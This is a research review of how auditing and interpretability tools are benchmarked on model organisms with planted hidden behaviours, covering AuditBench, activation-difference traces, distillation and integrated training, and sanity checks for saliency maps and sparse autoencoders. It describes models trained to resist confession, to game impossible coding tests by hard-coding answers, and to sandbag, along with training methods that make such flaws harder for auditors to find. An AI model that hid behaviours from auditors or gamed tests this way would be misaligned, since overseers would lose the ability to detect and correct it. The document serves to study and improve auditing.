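The original results appear in *AuditBench*, a blog post by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (March 2026). The agent succeeded about 37% of the time with chat alone. It did best, at over 50%, with two "scaffolded" black-box tools. One gets the target model to write the user's messages instead of the assistant's, and the other has it continue plain text outside the chat format. In both, a helper model writes up to 100 varied inputs, runs the target on all of them and returns the results.

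White-box tools had mixed results. The activation oracle did best, beating chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours in models with document training and SFT. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped less. In Shenoy and colleagues' later comparison, the best white-box tool reached 44% across all the models.

The target model's training affected the success rate at least as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51% on models with document training and SFT, and 22% on models with transcript training and KTO. On the transcript-trained KTO models, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

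In comments on the LessWrong copy of the post, one reader considered this significant evidence against using interpretability for audits. The models had been trained to resist black-box questioning, which should have favoured white-box tools, but those tools mostly did no better. Another reader agreed that this was discouraging but thought it counted mainly against current methods, since many kinds of white-box tool have not been tried.

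The second view seems closer to what the experiment tested. The autoencoder, oracle and logit lens tools return a fixed report on the target's activations for the same 50 prompts. The agent cannot choose new prompts, and the oracle always answers the same question. The scaffolded tools accept a hint from the agent and generate new inputs to suit it. None of the 13 configurations combines this scaffolding with ordinary chat, so some of the scaffolded tools' advantage may come from trying many varied prompts.

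### Two case studies

The blog post and the paper both describe a case in which sparse autoencoders helped the agent, but the post's text and figure caption identify different models. The text refers to KTO-trained models with the Anti AI Regulation behaviour (scepticism of specific AI laws), while the caption refers to an SFT-trained model with the Contextual Optimism behaviour (giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback).

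*AuditBench* describes a model with the planted behaviour Anti AI Regulation, trained using documents and SFT. The agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance. The autoencoder therefore helped, but it was not the best tool for this model, since activation oracles succeeded in 14 runs and two of the scaffolded tools in 15 each.

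For Contextual Optimism, no white-box tool helped. When the agent had the target write user messages, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model with SFT and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained model with SFT. The target wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested whether the target treated such users differently.

The target probably revealed the trigger because it had learned to imitate the users in its training conversations. Even the document-trained models were trained on 1,000 conversations showing their behaviour, which the researchers included in the anti-confession training to preserve that behaviour. A bias that developed without such conversations might be much harder to expose this way.

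### The tool-to-agent gap

Running the agent is expensive, so AuditBench also introduces static tests, which score a tool's output directly. In one, Haiku 4.5 reads the output once and makes ten guesses. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given the correct answer and decides whether each piece of output is strong evidence for it. A tool passes this second test on a model if at least a tenth of its output qualifies.

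Tools that do well on static tests often fail to raise the agent's success rate, a problem the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

Agents may not use a tool enough. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. The scaffolded version reliably exposed some behaviours in document-trained models, but agents with the plain version succeeded on those behaviours in only about 15% of runs. Agents also used prefilling badly, often starting the target's answer with words it would probably have written anyway.

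A noisy tool can distract the agent from approaches that would have worked. One tool supplied summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated system that probes models for bad behaviour. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used their questions to follow up on behaviours suggested in the summaries, such as self-preservation. Another tool steered the target's activations towards honesty, which often made it report misalignment it did not have. On models with document training and SFT, the agent did 5 and 11 percentage points worse with these tools, respectively, than with chat alone.

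Agents can also fail to draw the right conclusion from relevant evidence. One model was trained to pass impossible programming tests by writing the expected answers into its code. The autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model becoming increasingly enthusiastic during conversations, and the agents mistook this for sycophancy.

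Whether the gap counts against the tool depends on its cause. If the agent never used the tool, its failure is not evidence that the tool's output is useless. False leads count more clearly against the tool, since they would waste a human auditor's time too. If the agent has the right evidence but misses the conclusion, the static test may overrate the tool, because the test's judge already knows the answer. For example, features about programming formats look like strong evidence to someone who knows about the rigged code, but they also fit many innocent explanations.

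Comparing the two static tests can help distinguish these cases. If Sonnet recognises the evidence in a tool's output but Haiku cannot guess the behaviour from that output, the output may be clear only to a reader who already knows the behaviour. If Haiku guesses correctly but the agent fails with the same tool, the agent is probably using the tool badly.

AuditBench allows this comparison only roughly. Its static test of autoencoders uses features from one prompt, "What is your goal?", whereas the agent receives features from 50 prompts. The researchers also chose several tool settings to maximise the amount of strong evidence on 12 models trained with SFT. Those settings may work less well on other models, so part of the gap may reflect overfitting to the static test.

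Another check would be to repeat the audits with a stronger agent. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. If it did, much of the current ranking would reflect which tools are easiest for Haiku 4.5 to use. That ranking is still useful to a developer who plans to use a similar agent. Sheshadri and colleagues also reasonably argue that the agent's success reflects real use better than a static score does.

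Static tests require far fewer resources, and some later work relies on them. *NLA verbalizations on AuditBench Llama 70B* used both kinds of test to assess natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text and back. The tests covered only a selection of the translations because including the full translation of every token was not feasible.

Better output from an interpretability method can lead to better audits by an agent. Kocher and colleagues compared a fine-tuned model's word scores with the original model's and listed the words that fine-tuning had made more likely. On a different set of models from AuditBench, their lists contained more relevant words than an earlier method's, and an agent that read them also described the fine-tuning better. A short list of words may be easier for an agent to use than hundreds of feature descriptions.

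### Later methods and the original model

Shenoy and colleagues used AuditBench to test an introspection adapter, a small set of additional weights that makes a model describe its own behaviour. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have known behaviours, then trained a single adapter to make the copies report them. The AuditBench agent succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, against 53% with the next-best tool.

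An auditor can use the finished adapter without comparing the target with the original model, but the method still depends on the original because every training copy was made from it. To test this, the researchers planted two AuditBench behaviours in the original before making the copies. The adapter then reported the behaviours in 8% and 10% of responses, compared with 22% and 26% when they were added later. It can therefore detect some flaws already in the original, but it misses them more often than flaws added later.

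The adapter also reports behaviours that models do not have, especially behaviours from its own training. It reported some form of sandbagging in 33% of responses from two models that did sandbag, and in 16% of responses from AuditBench models that did not. AuditBench penalises such errors only when they displace the right answer. On a replica of the reward-model game, the adapter revealed 16 of the 52 behaviours but never the objective behind them, so it would not have met the standard set for the human teams.

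Other methods depend on the original more directly. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a white-box method that subtracts the original's weights from the target's and keeps only the main direction of change. It did much better than earlier methods on AuditBench's document-trained models but was near the baseline on transcript-trained ones. A black-box method from the same paper exaggerates differences between the two models' word scores and performs about as well. Another version of the black-box method compares the target with a reference that has a safety prompt. It doesn't need the original, so it is more useful to someone who has only the finished model.

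Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a small fraction of a model's adjustable weights on examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has a hidden tendency towards the behaviour should learn it faster than one that does not. In their AuditBench test, they compared against the original Qwen3-14B. In other experiments, they compared how fast one model learned different behaviours, which requires no original model. Both comparisons require the auditor to suspect the behaviour first, whereas the AuditBench agent has to work out for itself what the behaviour might be.

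Before running the test, Kane and colleagues checked whether 13 of AuditBench's smaller Qwen models had their documented behaviours. To pass, a model had to show the behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts that should trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only seven passed. The rule may be too strict for behaviours meant to be subtle, such as a slight bias towards Russia's interests, and the check did not cover the Llama models used for the main results. Still, when a model rarely shows its planted behaviour, an auditor may fail to find it because of the model, not the tool.

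## How the way a behaviour is planted changes the score

AuditBench planted the same behaviours using different kinds of training, and its agent succeeded more than twice as often on models with the easiest kind as on those with the hardest. But AuditBench did not ensure that the models showed those behaviours equally often. The harder models may have had weaker behaviours, or their training may have left fewer traces for a tool to find. Experiments since late 2025 have begun to distinguish between these explanations.

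### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by fine-tuning a finished model on examples about one subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this changes the model's activations even on unrelated text. They studied 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty were trained on synthetic documents containing false facts, six on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, and six to play Taboo. One was trained to prefer cats using only lists of numbers.

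The method needs both the fine-tuned model and the original. The researchers ran both on the first few tokens of 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and recorded the activations at the middle layer. They then subtracted one from the other and averaged over the samples:

δ̄ⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ [h_tuned(xᵢ, j) − h_original(xᵢ, j)],

where h(xᵢ, j) is the activation at token position j of sample xᵢ, and N is 10,000. They did this for each of the first five positions. Averaging cancels changes that depend on the particular text, so δ̄ⱼ mostly contains whatever fine-tuning added to every text.

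The researchers read δ̄ⱼ with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which worked better. For Patchscope, they wrote a prompt that repeats a word on each line, as in "cat → cat", and ends in a question mark. They inserted a scaled copy of δ̄ⱼ at the question mark and recorded the model's predictions for the next word. Because the prompt sets up a pattern of copying, the model tends to predict words for whatever the inserted vector represents. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". At the most informative position, 20% to 80% of the top twenty words were relevant to the training, depending on the group of models.

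The researchers also steered the fine-tuned model by adding α·δ̄ⱼ to its activations at every position while it wrote an answer, with α as large as possible without making the text incoherent. When they asked the financial model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about tripling your risk and buying high-growth stocks. Steered answers closely resembled the fine-tuning data, although the method never uses that data.

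To measure how much this helps an auditor, Minder and colleagues gave the word lists and steered answers to an agent built on GPT-5. The agent could also send five prompts to both models before describing the purpose of the fine-tuning, and another model graded the description from 1 to 5. The agent scored at least 2 on 91% of the organisms, compared with 39% for a black-box agent with fifty prompts. An agent could earn a 2 on a false-fact model just by naming the topic, such as cake baking. Grades of 4 or 5 required specific details, and the relative gap was wider there. The agent with the activation differences reached these grades on 30% of organisms, and the black-box agent on 1%.

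The traces were still readable when the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with a version from before its chat training. The agent identified the planted facts about as well, even though the difference now included everything the model had learned about being an assistant. Ordinary chat training on its own left little or no readable trace. A tool that reads average activation differences could therefore do very well on these organisms but find nothing in a model whose flaw came from broad training.

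Minder and colleagues think the cause is overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by always biasing them towards cakes, whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation along δ̄ⱼ with the corresponding part from the original model. This made predictions on the fine-tuning documents worse in all three models. On ordinary text, predictions improved in two of the models, as expected if the bias had been hurting them there. The third model's result was hard to interpret because replacing almost any part of its activations was disruptive.

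This explanation suggests that mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data would be an easy remedy. The researchers kept 40,000 documents about each false fact and added up to 80,000 samples of web text. Adding just 4,000 samples greatly reduced the traces, and with equal amounts of both, the agents' average grade never exceeded 2. But the models also learned the false facts less well. This effect was largest in a small Llama model, whose traces also disappeared fastest. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from planting a weaker behaviour.

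Readable traces do not prove that an organism is unrealistic either. Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *Narrow finetuning is different*, warn against extrapolating from narrow fine-tuning to other kinds of training, but also suggest that a future model's tendency to scheme might be noticeable even in unrelated contexts. If so, a real flaw could leave similar traces.

### One behaviour planted in seven ways

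*The Model Organism Lottery* compares ways of planting a behaviour while keeping its strength roughly constant. It uses three harmless behaviours: giving false advice about baking cakes (such as setting the oven to 450°F), favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in answers about military subjects. Each behaviour was planted in two models with about a billion parameters, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, using seven training methods, for a total of 42 models. Another 19 models repeat some of the training with reordered or regenerated data.

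Six of the methods start from a finished model, as most benchmarks do. The researchers trained it on transcripts that show the behaviour, synthetic documents that describe it, or preference pairs. The last uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one of two answers to the same prompt, in this case the one that showed the planted behaviour. Each kind of training had one version with only the relevant data and another that added an equal amount of unrelated data.

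The seventh method, integrated training, plants the behaviour while the model is still learning to be an assistant. OLMo's developers published the roughly 378,000 preference pairs they used in one stage of its training. The researchers modified or added pairs so that 1% to 2.5% of the total carried the planted behaviour, then ran the whole stage again. A small fraction of bad data in a large, varied dataset could accidentally create a flaw in much the same way. The Gemma version is less faithful, because the researchers had to add OLMo's preference stage to a Gemma model that had already finished its own training.

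The expression rate is the share of relevant prompts on which a model organism shows its planted behaviour. The researchers measured it on 435 prompts per behaviour, using another language model as judge, and adjusted the training until different versions of the same behaviour had similar rates. In the main OLMo models, the rates were 23% to 31% for cakes, 9% to 15% for Italian food and 75% to 81% for submarines. On 1,000 unrelated prompts, the behaviours hardly ever appeared.

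They then tried four white-box methods: activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. The Jacobian lens is similar to the logit lens but first estimates how the remaining layers would transform an activation. In the main tests, they applied these methods to activation differences on prompts unrelated to the planted behaviour. For instance, the activation oracle answered ten general questions about what the differences contained. Another language model read its answers and guessed the behaviour, and a judge compared the guesses with the planted behaviour.

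Models that expressed their planted behaviours at similar rates still had very different scores. Integrated training, which looked most like a developer's training, nearly always produced the lowest or second-lowest scores for oracles and steering. On average, oracles led to the right behaviour 10.8% of the time on integrated models, compared with 41.1% across all the directly trained models. An auditor who knew only the 41.1% average would greatly overestimate an oracle's chances on integrated models.

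### Learning a behaviour from another model

The researchers also made 96 models by distillation, training a student model to imitate a teacher model's answers to prompts on the relevant subject. Each student used one of the two base models and its teacher used the other. The researchers again matched expression rates, so a student showed the behaviour about as often as its teacher.

The table gives average oracle accuracy.

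| Models | Oracle accuracy |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO only | 10.8% |
| All students of trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of teachers trained on transcripts | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers trained with DPO on a finished model | 6.0% |
| Students of integrated DPO teachers | 4.8% |

Average accuracy was lower on students than on directly trained models for every behaviour and both base models, by 5 to 55 percentage points. The DPO results are the most useful to benchmark designers, because a student whose teacher had ordinary DPO training was at least as hard to interpret as an integrated model and took much less compute to make. Fine-tuning a finished model took about half an hour on one GPU, whereas integrated training took about four hours on four faster GPUs and required the original training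 data.

*The Model Organism Lottery* offers a possible explanation. Data that researchers write or rewrite to plant a behaviour often has an unnatural style, which the model learns along with the behaviour. A student model learns the behaviour only from answers in its teacher's usual style, so it has fewer stylistic quirks that could reveal the behaviour.

Learning from a teacher's answers is evidently not enough to make a behaviour hard to find. Six of the teachers had no special training and showed the behaviour only because their prompts instructed them to, and their students were much easier for oracles to read. However, this comparison is confounded, because some of these students brought up their behaviour on unrelated prompts, and a black-box investigator could identify it in some of them. All the students had a different base model from their teachers, and nobody has tested whether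 students that share their teacher's base model would be as hard to read.

Distilled models are a good test for tools that rely on crude traces of training. It is less clear that they are realistic, because a model can be hard to audit for reasons unrelated to how real flaws arise.

### Rankings that change with the behaviour and the tool

Apart from the low scores for integrated training, the ranking of the training methods was mostly inconsistent across the three behaviours, so researchers can't apply a fixed correction for each method. The base model also affected the rankings. OLMo and Gemma gave similar rankings for Italian food, with both oracles and steering, but substantially different ones for cakes.

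The logit lens provides an extreme example. The researchers measured how much probability it gave to submarine-related words in two OLMo models trained to mention submarines, one with DPO and one on transcripts, both without unrelated data. At the second-to-last layer, these words received about 10% of the probability in the DPO model and 0.3% in the transcript model. At the last layer, the figures were 21% and 69%. Training on transcripts therefore appears to hide the behaviour much better than DPO if only the second-to-last layer is tested, but worse if only the last layer is.

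Training methods affect tools differently, so the gap between two tools' scores also depends on how researchers trained the models. A benchmark that covers many behaviours but uses only one training method can therefore favour whichever tool suits that method.

Access to the original model also affects how much the score depends on the training method. Oracles' accuracy on the Italian-food models varied widely with the training method when they received the difference between a model and an earlier version, but was about the same for every method when they received only the finished model's activations. The tools generally did better with the difference, which requires a clean earlier version.

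Regenerating the training data had a large effect too. The researchers planted the submarine behaviour again, using preference pairs written entirely by a language model instead of pairs adapted from existing data. The new models expressed the behaviour at similar rates, but every method tested did worse on them, by widely varying amounts. Shuffling the order of the training examples made little difference. That is reassuring about random variation, but the researchers had the resources to check it only for the cake behaviour, which was hard to find anyway.

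### Whether unrelated data hides the traces

Mixing in unrelated data was much less effective than Minder and colleagues' results suggest. *The Model Organism Lottery* reports eight comparisons between OLMo models trained with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. With mixing, oracle accuracy fell substantially in two comparisons, rose substantially in two and stayed about the same in four. Among distilled students, mixing lowered accuracy by 17 points on average if their teachers had trained on transcripts and raised it by 10 points if their teachers had trained on documents.

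Minder and colleagues kept the number of relevant documents fixed, so the behaviour could weaken as they added other text. In the later study, researchers adjusted the training to keep the expression rate about the same, which rules out weaker behaviour as an explanation. But the models in a pair then differed in more than mixing. In the pair of OLMo models that learned to favour Italian food through DPO, the mixed model trained on 256 examples, while the unmixed model trained on 2,560 at a tenth of the mixed model's learning rate. A difference between the two could come from the mixing, the number of examples or the learning rate.

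The results differ even when the tool is the same. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, applied Patchscope to many of the same OLMo models, following Minder and colleagues' procedure. In the two models that had learned false cake facts from documents, 25% of the words Patchscope produced were relevant when the training data included an equal amount of unrelated text, and 23% were relevant when it did not. Mixing in unrelated text therefore did not lower the share of relevant words, even though the kind of training and the measure were the same as in Minder and colleagues' own mixing experiment.

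Differences between base models may be part of the reason, since Minder and colleagues also found that some models responded to mixing much more than others. Whatever the cause, benchmark designers cannot assume that adding unrelated data has made an organism realistic, and they have to measure the traces again afterwards.

### Damage to the rest of the model

Planting a behaviour can also make a model worse at other things. Wang and colleagues propose checking this before using the model to test interpretability tools. They start with whether the model shows the planted behaviour when the trigger is present and not when it is absent. They then compare the model with the original in four ways:

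- **General knowledge**: its accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice test.
- **Chat quality**: a language model's rating of its answers on a set of conversations called MT-Bench.
- **Natural reasoning**: how often a judge can tell its solutions to school mathematics problems from the original's. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.
- **Natural activations**: the share of words unrelated to the planted behaviour when Patchscope reads the activation difference.

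Few model organisms have been checked this thoroughly. In a table of eleven earlier studies, Wang and colleagues list three that reported only how often the planted behaviour appeared, including AuditBench and *The Model Organism Lottery*.

Wang and colleagues first re-examined 80 models from Pando, a collection of small models that answer yes or no by following hidden rules. The models' chat scores averaged 86% of the original model's, and a judge could recognise their reasoning about three times in four. Wang and colleagues then planted the same rules again with DPO, which largely repaired this damage. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general knowledge and chat quality had recovered most.

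A simpler version of this analysis, across the original 80 models, was misleading because some of the hidden rules were simpler than others. Simple rules are easier to guess, and learning them does less damage to a model. Models with better general abilities therefore seemed easier to interpret with nearly every tool. The same pattern appeared for an agent that saw only ten of a model's inputs and answers, even though the model's chat quality could not have affected that agent's success. Once the researchers accounted for the simplicity of the rules, none of the correlations remained significant. Comparing the same rule before and after retraining avoids the problem, because its simplicity does not change.

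They also re-examined 19 of the OLMo models from *The Model Organism Lottery*. After adjusting for differences between the three behaviours, they found that success with the logit lens correlated with general knowledge (+0.76), chat quality (+0.61) and natural reasoning (+0.58). This is surprising, since one might expect a planted behaviour to be harder to detect in a model that scores better on these measures.

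The +0.76 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. It holds only when the logit lens is applied to the finished model alone. When the logit lens is applied to the difference from the original model, the correlation is +0.16. For activation oracles, it is slightly negative in both settings and consistent with zero. The training method also explains most of the pattern, since models trained with DPO nearly always had both higher general knowledge and higher logit-lens scores than models trained on transcripts or documents. General knowledge could therefore correlate strongly with success without having any effect on it.

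A more basic problem is that the logit-lens scores behind this correlation are tiny. In the submarine models, at most about 0.1% of the probability goes to relevant words. Most of that signal comes from the middle layer, where the original study found it was no larger than a noise estimate obtained by scoring models for behaviours they did not have. The words the judge counted as evidence of submarines included "/sub" and "/nav", which look more like pieces of file paths. A high correlation with such a noisy score may be weak evidence of whether an auditor could find the behaviour.

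### Why the bias has no fixed direction

Wang and colleagues built more realistic organisms of their own. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to show one of three biases when answering medical questions: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, or giving Asian patients low doses. They then had an agent audit 163 of these models.

The relation between a model's ability and the visibility of its bias depended on which bias it had. The Jacobian lens revealed less of the gender bias in models with better chat quality (a correlation of −0.40), but more of the race bias in models with higher accuracy on medical questions (+0.49). These correlations use different measures of ability, so they are not directly comparable, but they do not support a general rule that damage makes a bias easier to see.

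The damage done by planting a behaviour could make a model either easier or harder to audit. The Pando models had learned to answer with a single word. When researchers asked one of the original models to explain its decision, it gave no explanation, while a retrained version with the same rule did. An auditor who relied on conversation would have found the original, damaged model harder to audit.

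Other side effects make a behaviour too obvious. *Your model organisms might be fried* (2026), an informal note from a team at Arcadia Alignment, examined AuditBench's smaller Qwen models that had been trained on documents. Of 18,584 responses, 15% mentioned the fictional assistant or company from the training data. The team judged 41% of a sample of these mentions to be unrelated to the prompt. About half of the unrelated mentions, or roughly 3% of all responses, also described the hidden behaviour as a documented fact. An auditor who sent a hundred ordinary prompts would probably see the behaviour described several times.

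According to the same note, many organisms follow instructions less well than the original models and express less consistent preferences, even when their MMLU scores hold up. Readers disagreed about how serious this is. One thought that only the preference result indicated a real problem, and that the models were still decent assistants, though their quirks were too conspicuous for testing audits. An AuditBench developer replied that the benchmark's main results used Llama, and that another reported failure, the Qwen models' trouble with written reasoning, probably came from a chat format the team had created for them.

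Since the bias can go in either direction, researchers cannot correct for it by lowering every benchmark score by a standard amount. The two-way bias also weakens the case for treating a tool's miss rate on planted flaws as a lower bound on its miss rate in real use, which assumes that planted flaws are at least as easy to find as real ones. That assumption is probably right for models with strong traces of narrow fine-tuning, but damage to a model may make a behaviour harder to detect.

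One way to reduce the damage is to average the weights of the trained model and the original:

W = (1 − q)·W_original + q·W_trained.

Setting q = 1 gives the trained model, and q = 0 gives the original. In one model with the age bias, Wang and colleagues could lower q to 0.8 without weakening the bias, and the model's general abilities recovered as q fell. They recommend this method, along with DPO in place of supervised fine-tuning. They advise against adding chat data without a specific reason, because it made the medical models' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. With one chat dataset, the share of reasoning written as bullet points rose from 1.5% to 11.1%. Their advice conflicts with Minder and colleagues' recommendation to add as much unrelated data as possible, but the medical models' activations already looked natural, so the extra data had little to fix.

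All of these checks measure naturalness against the original model. This is sensible for detecting damage, but a model that acquired a real flaw over months of training might differ from any clean version in many ways. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that people could optimise for their criteria without making organisms more realistic.

### What matching expression rates rules out

Matching organisms on expression rate, meaning how often they show the planted behaviour on relevant prompts, removes a common explanation for why one is easier to audit than another. Without matching, a new training method may seem to defeat auditing tools only because it planted the behaviour badly. *The Model Organism Lottery* addresses this objection by matching its models, and the differences between them are often too large for the remaining gaps in expression rate to plausibly explain.

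The match is only approximate, though. The OLMo models trained to favour Italian food did so at rates from 9.2% to 14.5%. The original model's rate was already 3%, so training added about 6 points in the model with the lowest rate and 11.5 in the one with the highest. Part of that gap is sampling error, but the behaviour could be nearly twice as strong in one model as in the other.

Two models with the same rate can also behave differently. A cake model might reach 30% by repeating two of its eight false facts reliably or by stating all of them occasionally. A judge that records only whether a behaviour appears scores a passing mention of submarines the same as an answer that dwells on them. The researchers checked that the behaviours were rare on unrelated prompts and hard for a black-box investigator to identify, and they left out the few models that failed these checks. They acknowledge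 that small differences remained.

Matching also doesn't show how the expression rate itself affects a tool's performance. The behaviours with higher rates tended to be easier to find, but they were also different behaviours, and submarines may be easier to recognise in a list of words than bad baking advice. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to plant the same behaviour at several rates. They would also need to test rates much lower than those in these experiments, which were around 10% or higher, because a dangerous behaviour that appears once in 10,000 relevant prompts could matter a great deal in a widely used model.

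The models were also small. The researchers chose harmless habits because a model with a billion parameters may be unable to deceive or deliberately underperform in any sophisticated way. A tendency to deceive may lack the distinctive vocabulary that comes with a habit of mentioning submarines. The medical experiments used larger models and more serious behaviours, but they did not include integrated training.

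Integrated training covers only one stage of a model's development. A flaw could also arise in pretraining, when the model learns from a large collection of text, or in later reinforcement learning. *The Model Organism Lottery* predicts, but does not test, that the earlier a behaviour is planted, the harder it will be to find, because it will be more entangled with everything else the model learns. If this is right, accuracy on flaws that arise early in training may be even lower than the 10.8% measured on integrated models.

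## Baselines and controls that show what a score measures

Even on perfectly realistic model organisms, a high score is evidence for a method only if simpler methods score lower. The crudest check is to break the model and see whether the method's results change.

### Scrambling the model

If a saliency map explains what a network has learned, the map should look different when the network has learned nothing. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, one layer at a time from the output back, and compared the map at each stage with the original.

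Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed even when every layer was random. The plain gradient map and Grad-CAM did change, so they passed. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs of the values, which separate evidence for a label from evidence against it, were scrambled almost immediately. Someone judging the maps by eye could easily have missed that change.

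In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network cannot have learned what a handwritten zero looks like, because its labels were unrelated to the images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit.

A map that is the same for a trained and a random network is no use for debugging the trained one. A method passes this test if its maps for the two networks differ, but that shows only that the maps depend on the weights. A program that converted the weights into a pattern of dots would also pass without explaining anything about the network.

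Whether a saliency method fails a sanity check depends on the choice of images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, with one network trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation passed, because it highlighted the relevant object for each network and its maps looked different from a random network's. When an image contains only one object, a correct map and an uninformative one may both highlight it, so the test cannot easily distinguish them.

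Scores for sparse autoencoder features can fail to distinguish trained models from random ones, even when the features themselves differ. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, some trained and some with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then used the description to judge whether marked words in a text activated it. In many settings, the ROC-AUC for these judgements was about as high for the random models as for the trained ones.

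When the researchers gave each word a new random representation every time it appeared, scores fell almost to chance. A random model still represents each word consistently, so an autoencoder can learn a feature that responds to one particular word, and such a feature is easy to describe accurately. Features in later layers became less tied to single words in the trained models, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract ideas, but not in the random models. The score did not reflect this difference.

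A high average score on a large model is poor evidence that an autoencoder's features reflect anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues do not conclude, however, that autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models. Random models scored relatively low at the smallest sizes, and an earlier study of one-layer models found a clear gap between trained and random ones.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder's encoder determines which features are active, and its decoder stores a direction in activation space for each feature. The researchers froze one of these at random values and trained the rest. In a milder "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random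 starting point. (Identical directions have a similarity of 1 and perpendicular ones 0.)

They report that these baselines match fully trained autoencoders on standard tests, including some from the SAEBench collection. That is mostly true of the soft-frozen version. Its features scored 0.88 for how well a language model could describe them, compared with 0.90 for full training, and it did as well or better at causal editing. Causal editing tests whether changing some features can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language spoken there.

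But the soft-frozen decoder had plenty of room to learn, so it is not very random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction perpendicular to that starting point. In Gemma 2 2B, the model used, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The strictly frozen versions explained 58% and 60% of the variance in activations, compared with 85% for a fully trained autoencoder, and scored about 0.6 on causal editing, compared with 0.72 to 0.74.

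The result for sparse probing, which picks the single feature that best separates two kinds of text, is more damaging. Fully trained autoencoders reached an accuracy of 0.70 and those with a frozen random encoder reached 0.65, while guessing would give 0.50. Three quarters of the improvement over guessing therefore required no learned encoder. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance.

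Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activations, each the sum of a few of 3,200 known directions, so they knew what an autoencoder should find. When some directions were much more common than others, four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions and the fourth recovered 43%, and nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common. If real models are similar, autoencoders are most likely to miss features for rare behaviour, and a good reconstruction score would not show that they were missing.

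### Simpler methods with the same access

An autoencoder that beats a random baseline may still be worse than a simple probe on the same activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. They trained a simple classifier on the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose average strength differed most between the two classes, and compared it with logistic regression and four other standard methods applied directly to the activations of Gemma 2 9B.

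Anyone who tries many autoencoder probes and reports the best test result will sometimes beat the baseline by luck. To avoid this, the researchers simulated a practitioner who picks the method that does best on validation data and then measures its performance on separate test data. They compared the practitioner's results with and without autoencoder probes among the options. When training data was plentiful and autoencoder probes were available, the practitioner chose one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than without those probes.

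The researchers expected autoencoders to help more when data was poor, because a probe should overfit less on a few meaningful features than on thousands of raw activations. They tried training sets with as few as two examples and sets in which one class made up 5% of the data. Autoencoder probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any setting, although the practitioner chose them for up to 40 tasks.

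Validation data is a poor guide when its labels are wrong or the test data differs in kind, so for those cases the researchers compared an autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression. On average, logistic regression did better on both mislabelled data and unfamiliar data, such as text translated into another language.

An advantage of autoencoder probes is that people can read descriptions of their features. In a task about spotting the phrase "living room", one of the eight selected features responded to scientific equipment. Keeping only the feature that a language model ranked most relevant raised ROC-AUC on unfamiliar data by 0.024. The researchers also used feature descriptions to look for misleading signals and bad labels in datasets, but found that simple methods without autoencoders could achieve similar results.

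In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used probes for a task more relevant to safety, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, and tested them on a kind of jailbreak missing from the training data. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, and probes built from autoencoder features did worse. If the ordinary probes had done badly, the autoencoder probes' scores might have seemed good.

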